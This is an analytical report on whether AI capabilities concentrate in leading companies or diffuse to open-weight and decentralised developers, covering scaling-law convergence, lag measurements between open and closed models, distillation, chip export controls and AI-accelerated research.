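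Even a scale-neutral improvement has two effects, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. It makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets a given budget buy better performance, which helps the largest developers too (the performance effect).

In one model, performance is p = f(i), where i is the money spent on training and f depends on the price of computing and the efficiency of the algorithms. Cheaper computing or better algorithms raise f(i) for every i. A group with a small budget therefore gets every ability eventually, but later than a company with a larger budget.

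The cost of training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Yet Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to keep their lead unless there is a ceiling on absolute performance, and to extend it if they increase their spending faster than others.

In language models, better methods have mattered most to developers below the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Among major developers, the smallest training run to reach a modest score shrank by a factor of 50. The compute used to train the best model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, and compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the best models'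 performance.

That split between compute and methods is a little artificial if many methods depend on scale. Mertens and colleagues assume that a given improvement in methods multiplies everyone's compute by the same amount. If the Transformer makes each extra FLOP more valuable, they may credit compute with progress that also needed the Transformer. This makes no practical difference to a small developer, which would still need the compute to get the benefit.

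### The case for convergence

Some of the researchers who found that large developers gain more from better algorithms have also argued that small ones will catch up. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) base this argument on the diminishing returns to compute. As a model approaches the lowest possible loss, further spending reduces its loss less and less, so a developer with far less money can eventually reach nearly the same loss.

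They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The effective compute of the $1,000 model therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. They take excess loss to be 1,070 × C^−0.155, with 10²⁰ FLOP at the start. Their formula gives the following results:

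| Years | Leader's budget | Excess loss, $1,000 model | Excess loss, leading model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader keeps spending more. The leading model typically gives the correct next token 22 percent more probability than the $1,000 model does after three years, but only 3 percent more after 15 years. The timing depends heavily on the scaling law. With an exponent of 0.057, from older work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, the peak comes after roughly ten years.

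Small budgets catch up with large ones faster in running models than in training them. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume that the size of model someone can run on a fixed budget grows 9-fold a year, until they can afford to run the leading model. They found that the best models costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, though these cheap models may come from companies with enormous training budgets. Their data on training was much poorer and the results were inconclusive, but the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

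They also list reasons why the model could fail. It assumes that everyone learns from the same fixed body of human text, and that only so much can be learned from it. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data let an AI system learn things that aren't in that text, and the floor for that learning may be much lower or absent. Also, a very small advantage can decide who wins a competition.

### How much the last errors matter

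The disagreement is about whether the performance people care about has a ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson measure performance by loss, which has a floor, and by benchmark scores, which can't exceed 100 percent. Pilz and colleagues expect the lead to last if there is no ceiling, but agree that smaller developers can catch up when there is one. For example, programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget barely improves them.

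In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same group at MIT, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that two developers' scores on any measure with an upper limit eventually converge, even if one developer's compute grows exponentially faster than the other's. Scores on a measure without a limit converge only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute, which is extremely slow. Most of the unlimited measures they discuss grow faster than that, so the leader keeps an advantage.

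The same models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose a single mistake ruins a task, and one model makes a mistake on 0.1 percent of steps and another on 0.01 percent. On a ten-step task, they succeed 99.0 and 99.9 percent of the time, a difference that hardly matters to someone who checks the work anyway. On longer tasks, the first model has an even chance of finishing about 690 steps and the second about 6,900, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to leave a model alone for a week.

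By this measure, the $1,000 model in the table falls further behind over time. Its excess loss is 1.8 times the leader's after three years and 19 times after 15. In a simple theory from Fogelson and colleagues, the error rate at each step is proportional to excess loss, so the leader could handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the $1,000 model could after three years and 19 times as long after 15. Halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute under the scaling law they use, so a small developer can't easily close the gap by spending a little more.

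An open group that needs a reliable model for sorting documents or answering routine questions has good reason to expect convergence with the leading companies, but a group that wants to compete with them on months-long research projects does not. Chess shows both outcomes. A cheap phone can beat the world champion, so it is good enough for playing against people, but a stronger program may still beat the phone.

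According to Fogelson and colleagues, scale-dependent methods don't change the long-run result for measures with a ceiling. They have the same effect as faster growth in the leader's budget. The performance gap may still grow before it shrinks. If the leader can use that time to win customers or set standards, its rivals may gain little from matching its performance later.

Both arguments also assume that everyone can use the same improvements. If companies keep their best methods to themselves, small developers will improve more slowly than the $1,000 model in the table. Fogelson and colleagues point out that convergence on measures with a ceiling requires only that some progress continues to be shared, but it takes longer when less is shared.

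## Whether an advance stays with the developer that makes it

When an AI company finds a better method, other developers can obtain it if the company publishes it, releases a model built with it, sells access to such a model, or loses an employee who understands it. The company can close each of these routes, though not always completely.

### Papers, weights, outputs and people

Publication gives other developers the most information about an advance, because a paper explains how the method works. Google's researchers published DiLoCo in 2023, and a year later Prime Intellect was using it to train INTELLECT-1.

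A company closes this route by keeping its results secret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let the evaluation group METR study its research for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, but kept the right to redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the missing material. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks it knows things its competitors don't yet know.

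Releasing a model's weights shares its abilities without revealing the full method. Anyone who downloads Moonshot's Kimi K3 can run it, fine-tune it and count its layers, but can't see its training data. The weights are often enough for other developers to build on, and both INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2 began with weights from Chinese companies. A developer can end this sharing by keeping its next model private, and a government could end it by law. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it.

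Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student's developer can see the teacher's probabilities, training reduces

Σ p × log(p ÷ q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers every possible next token. Suppose the teacher gives "rain" 70 percent, "snow" 25 percent and "hail" 5 percent. The student can learn all three figures from one example. A customer of a closed model usually gets only the text, here probably "rain", and would need many answers to find out how likely "snow" was.

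The text is still valuable because it can contain complete worked solutions. INTELLECT-3's early fine-tuning used such solutions from DeepSeek's R1. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* gives output prices of $50 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5 and $4.40 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. At those prices, a million solutions of 10,000 tokens each would cost $500,000 from Claude or $44,000 from GLM. INTELLECT-3's cluster would have cost about $2 million at the hobbyist's price, so bought solutions can be a fairly cheap addition to a project of that size.

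Companies can forbid competitors to distil their models and block accounts that seem to be doing it. But a million requests spread over 5,000 accounts and a month come to about seven per account per day, which looks like ordinary use. The surest defence is not to sell access at all. A company that does sell it can hide the model's reasoning and show only the final answer, which gives a competitor's model much less to learn from.

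Employees who change jobs take with them an understanding of what worked and what failed. Knowing what failed saves the new employer from repeating expensive runs. Confidentiality agreements can protect code and documents, but an engineer will still remember which approach to try first. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. However, hiring mainly spreads advances to other rich companies, because a small open project can rarely match the pay.

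### Measuring the lag

The combined effect of these routes appears in how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. If an open model comes out on date D with a score of S, then

lag = D − T

where T is the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored at least S.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how far open-weight models lag, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026. The lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

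By 3 December nobody had released a better open model than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model is released. If releases come at regular intervals, the average lag is the lag at release plus half an interval. A developer that releases every six months and is two months behind at each release is therefore five months behind on average.

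Other general measures give similar results. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It reports an average lag of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026, compared with three months in the previous estimate from October 2025. Mozilla's September 2026 report estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. In those data, the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)).

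Open models are further behind in some areas. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

Public benchmarks may also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, as on public ones. Biases in the testing and in the formula could explain part of this difference. Benchmark owners often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and those companies may run the models badly. The formula is biased because the first model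 to pass a given score has often done so partly by luck. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so luck tends to make T too early and the lag too long. Even so, the longer lags on cybersecurity and furniture suggest that four months is too low for at least some abilities.

It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't trust the result, because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure on a related index was 93 days.

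In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring every model with a single set of tests, because each benchmark can only separate models from a particular era. Once most models get nearly everything right on a test, a model that has only caught up on old problems looks level with the leader. They also point out that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for paid work, while GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Kimi K3 was far more useful than R1, although its lag behind the leading models was only 35 days shorter. Access to useful AI can therefore improve a lot even when the lag stays roughly constant.

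A lag in months also measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current score, rather than how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 368. Anthropic had gone from 337 to 368 in 93 days or less, but Moonshot could take much longer.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these figures start counting when a closed model becomes publicly available, although its developer has had it for longer. Open developers also keep their models for a while before releasing the weights. Allowing for both gives

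lag in ability = measured lag + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay.

Suppose Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for three months before its release, and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro for one. The real lag would have been about four months, instead of the two months between their releases. Developers mostly keep these delays secret, so outsiders can't make this correction properly.

Some strong models are released late or never. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, discusses an unreleased system called Model 2. It scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic might consider it too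 dangerous or too helpful to competitors to release. Such a model doesn't appear in a public index, and outsiders can't distil it.

Distillation may help keep the measured lag short. If followers learn partly from the answers of released models, they can start only when a model goes on sale, which is also when the measurement starts. A company that waits three months longer before selling a model could extend its lead over those followers by three months without changing the measured lag. Published lags therefore probably underestimate how far ahead the leading companies are, though they are still good estimates of how long the public waits for an open alternative.

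### Who makes the open models

The strongest open weights come from a few well-funded companies, most of them Chinese, that train models on large clusters they own or rent, so a short lag doesn't mean that scattered groups are close behind. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Without the Chinese companies, Amazon Ergo would have led the open models on 3 December, with a lag of 177 days instead of 93.

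Even these companies have never held the lead. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The average gap for open models since January 2026 is at the bottom of that range.

Groups that develop models openly are much further behind. Feuer put Marin's Snowball nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size. Covenant-72B, from 2026, scored about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023. These comparisons use different tests and model sizes, so the lags can't simply be added together. But they suggest that these groups are years behind the frontier, compared with a few months for the Chinese companies.

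### Curbs on copying and on remote chips

The Chinese companies' engineers had been using Nvidia's chips in data centres outside China, which avoided the need to import them. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 makes this harder by requiring the owners of such data centres to have a licence for advanced AI chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*.

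*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) describes pressure on both Chinese developers' supply of chips and their copying of American models. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips.

That would matter even if every new Kimi model were 64 days behind the frontier on release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was. With six months between releases, Moonshot's average lag would be about five months. With a year between releases, it would be about eight. The overall lag of open models would grow less if DeepSeek, Z.ai or an American company released good models in the meantime, but DeepSeek and Z.ai are subject to the same rule.

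This would affect scattered groups indirectly, because they would have older models to start from. The curbs could also push Chinese companies to develop better ways of training on scattered or weaker chips, just as slow home connections pushed Pluralis to compress activations. If the companies published their results, other groups could use them too. This is speculative, and a company with fewer chips might also decide to publish less.

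### Companies that use AI to do AI research

AI systems that help with research could give the leading companies a further advantage, since a company can use its best models long before anyone else can.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

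Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. The drop could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from those developers, but METR offered two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

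The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models could argue that progress has been steady except for one sudden jump. That argument is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included.

A simple calculation shows how a difference in speed would affect the lag. Suppose a follower is four months behind a leader, and both have been improving at the same rate. Then only the leader doubles its speed. The gap in ability in the table is in months of progress at the old rate.

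| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap in ability | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 months |
| 4 | 8 | 4 months |
| 8 | 12 | 6 months |
| 12 | 16 | 8 months |

If a developer four months ahead doubles its pace and the follower keeps its own, the measured lag stays at four months for the next four months, because the follower is still reaching levels the leader passed before speeding up. By the end of that time, the gap in ability has doubled. A stable lag of about four months in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that automated research isn't helping the leaders pull away.

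The table assumes that the follower's research doesn't speed up at all, which is unlikely because followers can buy access to the leaders' public models or download open ones. The leader's exclusive advantage is the difference between its best internal agents and the ones that everybody can use.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on the ECI has recently made AI research about 9 percent more productive. The average gap between open and closed models is 8 points, which compounds to 1.09⁸, or about 2, so a company's agents could make its research about twice as productive as the best open agents would. This is a rough estimate, because the 9 percent figure rests on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

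Cunningham and colleagues use the same figure to ask whether progress could keep speeding up without more chips or people. They estimate that this would take a gain of at least 15 percent per point. At 9 percent, better models still speed up the next round of research, but each round adds less than the last unless the company also adds researchers or computing. A small lead in research agents would then be less likely to grow into a very large one by itself. However, they found that the gain per point has been rising, and they published their estimate in September 2026, two months before METR's assessment.

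### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more detail on how much research a leading company hands over to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents' success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours. Researchers had also changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task rather than better models.

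Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing complex code for running models. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked about, but said that OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

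Gains spread partly because people take their ideas with them when they change companies. This could happen less if agents have more of the ideas, because an agent's ideas stay in the records of the company that runs it. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. A company that made this trade would have fewer people who could take its methods elsewhere. For now, people still choose most of the problems and read the results, so they can take a good deal of knowledge with them when they leave.

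Using agents on this scale is expensive. In October the median OpenAI researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes how quickly this use has been growing. At the median rate, a team of ten, about the size of Marin's, would use $6 million worth in 250 days, more than the estimated $4 million that Marin 535B's chips would have cost to rent. Open models at a tenth of the price would cut this to $600,000, but the agents would be weaker.

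### Learning from use

A company can also improve its models by learning from the people who use them. When a programmer keeps, corrects or deletes a model's code, that choice shows how good the code was. The company can use many such choices as rewards in reinforcement learning, release the improved model, and collect more choices from its users. Continual learning, in the strictest sense, goes further by letting a model learn while it works instead of waiting for the next training run.

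The number of users matters because each choice provides little information. Suppose a change to a model raises the share of successful sessions from 60 to 61 percent. Detecting that improvement reliably, by the usual statistical standards, takes about 75,000 sessions, split evenly between the old and new versions. A service with 10 million sessions a day can collect them in about eleven minutes. A project with 1,000 sessions a day needs two and a half months, and by then its model may be out of date.

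Open models have many users, but their developers often don't see what those users do. Anyone can run a downloaded model privately, and hosting companies run open models for their own customers. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. In August, DeepSeek's models received more requests through OpenRouter than any other developer's, according to Mozilla. If learning from use becomes important, some of the advantage may go to hosting companies and to companies like Cursor, which build a product around someone else's model.

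It is uncertain how much learning from use will matter. A model that keeps training on new material tends to lose older skills (catastrophic forgetting), and users often reward answers that please them over answers that are right. The companies' published figures don't settle the question. OpenAI's November report covers agent use, experiments, code and benchmark scores, none of which measures how much its models learn from customers. The title of The Transcript Desk's interview with Jakub Pachocki, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, also refers to hype. Learning from use is therefore better seen as a possible source of concentration than as an explanation for the present lag.

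An open project could try to match a company's data by asking its own users to share theirs. Ten thousand small services that each pooled 1,000 sessions a day would together have as many as the large service in the example. They would have to agree on a format and protect people's privacy, and they would learn most if they all ran the same model.

### Cheaper labour for small projects

Agents can also help small groups, which often lack engineers. OpenAI's agents were best at checking on training runs, work that a ten-person team would otherwise have to stay up at night to do during a run of several months.

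Labour can also take up a larger share of a small budget. Suppose a group with $5 million spends $2 million on salaries and $3 million on chips, while a company with $500 million spends $50 million on salaries and $450 million on chips. If agents halve the cost of labour for both, and both spend the savings on chips, the group can buy 33 percent more computing and the company only 6 percent more. The company then has about 119 times as much computing as the group, down from 150 times. Paying for the agents reduces this benefit, and would eliminate it at OpenAI's rate of use.

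*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) is the best example of what agents can do with small models. AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A small lab could use agents in the same way on its own model. However, the problems were easy to measure, which helped the agents, and a leading company ran the project.

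The agents still need chips to test their ideas. For a small model, one test might take eight chips for ten hours, or $232 at the hobbyist's price of $2.90 per chip-hour, so a hundred ideas would cost about $23,000. But some improvements become apparent only in larger runs. A test with a hundredth of the computing used to train Marin 535B would take about 15,000 chip-hours and cost $43,500. Testing a hundred ideas at that size would cost as much as training Marin 535B itself.

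## Why forecasts of the direction are unreliable

Arguments about whether computing will spread or concentrate are much older than language models. For decades the best-known rule on the subject favoured concentration.

### When a larger computer was the better buy

Herb Grosch, an American computer scientist, proposed the rule in 1953. A multiplication then cost about four cents on a desk calculator, while a large computer could do 25 for one cent. Grosch concluded that doing a calculation ten times as cheaply took a machine a hundred times as fast. In other words, price rises with the square root of speed:

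price ∝ speed^0.5

If a computer's speed rose with the square of its price, a computer at four times the price would be 16 times as fast. Four offices that each bought a small computer would have four units of speed between them, but one shared machine for the same money would give them 16. If the rule held, it made sense to centralise.

The evidence for Grosch's law was always thin. According to The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025), Kenneth Knight's analysis of early computers came out close to Grosch's figure, but the data for individual years fit it poorly, and too little public data survives to test later years. In 1985, Phillip Ein-Dor's *Grosch's law re-revisited* found that the law seemed to hold among computers of similar size but not between size classes, so a small computer could be better value than a mainframe. Two years later,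 Haim Mendelson's *Economies of scale in computing* found no advantage of size. By the early 1990s, cheap microprocessors had replaced most of the larger machines.

Grosch had anticipated the challenge and rejected it. In *Grosch's Law Revisited*, written in Computerwoche about 25 years after the original rule, he pointed out that a $5,000 desktop machine needs disks, memory, printers and software before it can do much. He argued that the cost of "real work" would still follow his law.

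The shift from mainframes to personal computers is a poor parallel for AI in several ways. A personal computer could do a shop's accounts on its own, but small computers that train one model together have to keep exchanging data. A shop also needs only enough speed for its accounts, while more computing keeps producing better models. In *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak of Harvard and OpenAI compares today's AI systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, but concludes that AI systems, unlike the computers of the 1970s, are getting bigger.

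The advantage of large owners has also changed. Under Grosch's law, a large machine was better value than a small one. Large and small systems now use similar chips, and The Shape of Code attributes the savings of large ones to bulk discounts and to fixed costs spread over many machines. If someone invents a chip that is better value, data centres can buy it too, as happened with the microprocessor, which put computers on people's desks and also made the cloud companies possible. The Chip Letter's *Why Are There No Minicomputers Any More?* describes how thousands of servers with processors derived from desktop machines became the cheapest way to supply a lot of computing.

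The parallel works better for running finished models. A desktop computer that answers its owner's questions quickly enough is useful even if a data centre could do the same work for less.

### Predictions that events have refuted

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, relied on a judgment about communication between chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to sell China any chip that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips and scored at least 4,800 for speed. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, a manufacturer could avoid it by slowing a chip's links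 without slowing its arithmetic.

Nvidia made two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, that fell outside US export controls. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that they performed almost as well as the originals in practice and that hundreds of thousands went to China. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips outside the controls could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The agency dropped the bandwidth condition from the controls, and its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), gave recent technological developments as one reason.

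The new rule also guards against buyers who combine many small chips. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a data-centre chip needs a full licence if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 in total and at least 5.92 per square millimetre. Suppose a manufacturer replaces an 800-square-millimetre chip that scores 6,000 with three chips that are each a third of the size and score 2,000. Each new chip falls below 4,800 but still needs a licence, because it scores 7.5 per square millimetre.

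The 2022 rule failed because a moderate cut in bandwidth made the chips only slightly less useful. This doesn't show that bandwidth is unimportant, because a much larger reduction could still matter. A home connection of 100 megabits per second, for example, is more than 20,000 times slower than the old limit.

An internal Google document from April 2023 contained the opposite prediction. Its writer, whom Fortune (2023) named as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, argued that Google and OpenAI had "no moat", meaning no lasting protection against competitors, and that open models would overtake both. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text that May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and added that they disagreed with it.

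Sernau was writing weeks after the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked, when hobbyists were improving the model with adapters that cost about $100 each. He argued that giant models were slowing Google down. He thought the best models in the long run would be the ones people could improve quickly, and he urged Google to focus more on models with fewer than 20 billion weights.

That part was wrong, at least for the most capable models. Over the next two years, developers trained the best models with far more computing, and Mertens and colleagues found that the computing accounted for most of those models' performance. The leading open models have also become very large. GLM 5.3, for example, has 753 billion weights.

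Sernau's evidence came largely from ordinary conversation. One of his examples was Koala, a model that cost $100 to train. In more than half of its comparisons with ChatGPT, people either preferred Koala or had no preference. In conversation, a small model can soon look nearly as good as a large one, so the result was little evidence of how Koala would do on harder work.

Sceptics of scattered training have also had to concede part of their case. Cruz recalls that when Macrocosmos launched its network in June 2025, most people in the field thought that splitting a model across ordinary internet connections was either impossible or too inefficient to matter. Cruz disagreed with them and may be exaggerating their position. Such training is possible, though. Pluralis-8B had trained on more than 500 billion tokens by May 2026, and Orion-100B kept a much larger model running for two days. It is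 much harder to determine whether the method is too inefficient to matter.

### Predictions that are still undecided

Sernau also wrote that open models "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed its stance towards open source. He gave no date, so the forecast can't strictly be proven wrong. Three and a half years later, open models were still about four months behind the best closed ones on average.

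His claim about customers is hard to judge. He thought people wouldn't pay for a restricted model if a free one was comparable in quality. Many do pay for Claude Fable 5, at about 11 times the price of GLM-5.2. They may value something other than quality, such as reliability or support. Or open models may not yet be comparable for the work these customers do, in which case nobody has tested the claim.

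Sernau was more accurate about how advances spread. He expected researchers who left Google to take its methods with them, and he advised building on existing models instead of starting from scratch. Small developers, including Prime Intellect with INTELLECT-3, have done very well with that approach. But they depend on other companies to keep training new base models, as the hobbyists of 2023 depended on Meta.

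In August 2025 Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* that the ability to train models was spreading. His two main reasons were that larger base models seemed to be bringing much smaller improvements than before, and that reinforcement learning looked simple and cheap enough for many organisations. He also quoted the AI commentator Nathan Labenz, who thought a scattered but well-organised group could probably gather the resources to train a model as good as recent frontier ones.

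No scattered group has done this. Covenant-72B, the largest attempt, scored about as well as a Meta model from 2023. Progress at the frontier hasn't levelled off either. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by autumn 2026 as in the previous period. But METR measured finished models, so its result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from larger base models, and Stanley could still be partly right about those.

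He made one factual mistake that bears on the argument. He wrote that the US chip controls had restricted only the connections between chips, when the 2022 rule also set a threshold for speed. Still, he concluded cautiously that it was "hard to know" where progress would come from and how accessible the necessary resources would be, and that judgment has held up better than the bolder ones.

At a debate in San Francisco in October 2025, a leading researcher made the best-known sceptical remark, that pretraining a model on scattered machines was "like fighting gravity". Cruz, who spoke for the other side, reports the remark without naming the researcher, so the full argument behind it is missing.

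Covenant-72B and Orion-100B don't refute the remark, which is best understood as a claim about cost rather than possibility. The evidence on cost is incomplete because neither project compared its model with an identical one trained in a data centre. If η is between 0.5 and 0.65, as the more favourable estimates suggest, cheap enough hardware could make up for the extra cost.

### Where people stand in late 2026

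People currently disagree less than they appear to, because they are predicting different things. Barak writes about the most capable systems, which he expects to need ever more chips, data and electricity. He worries that concentrated power could be the "default path", but he doesn't think the technology makes it inevitable. Laws and institutions can still determine who controls large systems and who benefits from them.

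In October 2026, the Decentralization Research Center published a survey of alternatives to concentrated AI, based partly on 36 interviews with people who build or study them. The survey concludes that these alternatives don't depend on matching frontier models, and that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated while working alternatives exist for everything else. These findings are compatible with Barak's technical forecast, because someone who wants a useful model under local control can get one even if the largest models keep growing in a few companies' data centres.

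Pluralis and Macrocosmos contradict Barak. Long (2024) makes Pluralis' case in *Decentralized Training Looms*, based more on how much computing a network could gather than on its price. Long argues that customers can easily switch to the best model, so a developer can afford expensive training by spreading the cost over many users. If more computing makes better models, whoever gathers the most will win, and a network that pays its participants could gather more than any company. Bitcoin miners, for example, used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times the 0.24 gigawatts that would power the 350,000 H100 chips Meta planned to have by the end of 2024.

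The comparison has become less favourable since then. Forecasters expect a single training run to need about 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts is only 3.4 times that. Mining equipment also can't train models, so Long's argument works only if owners buy or contribute tens of gigawatts of other chips. Training is also much harder to divide and check than mining.

Cruz relies more on price. Macrocosmos hopes that older, idle and interruptible chips will make training over the internet cheaper than training in a data centre. Cruz expects the later stages of the Orion project to provide definitive evidence, but the first stage avoided most of the difficulties. Both companies also make their money building these networks, so they have a financial interest in being right.

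Epoch AI takes a middle position. It thinks training over the internet at frontier scale is technically feasible, but doubts that the networks will gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. It expects the networks to trail by less than their present size suggests, and to produce larger open models if they keep releasing their weights. Ege Erdil, an Epoch researcher, had earlier been more pessimistic about technical feasibility. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, he called it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers, but he was much less sure about reinforcement learning, which he said researchers understood less well.

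### Why progress on a method doesn't settle the direction

The same method often helps both large companies and smaller groups. Google developed DiLoCo for its own data centres, and Prime Intellect used it to connect volunteers' computers. Epoch AI notes that Meta has also done significant research on such methods. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

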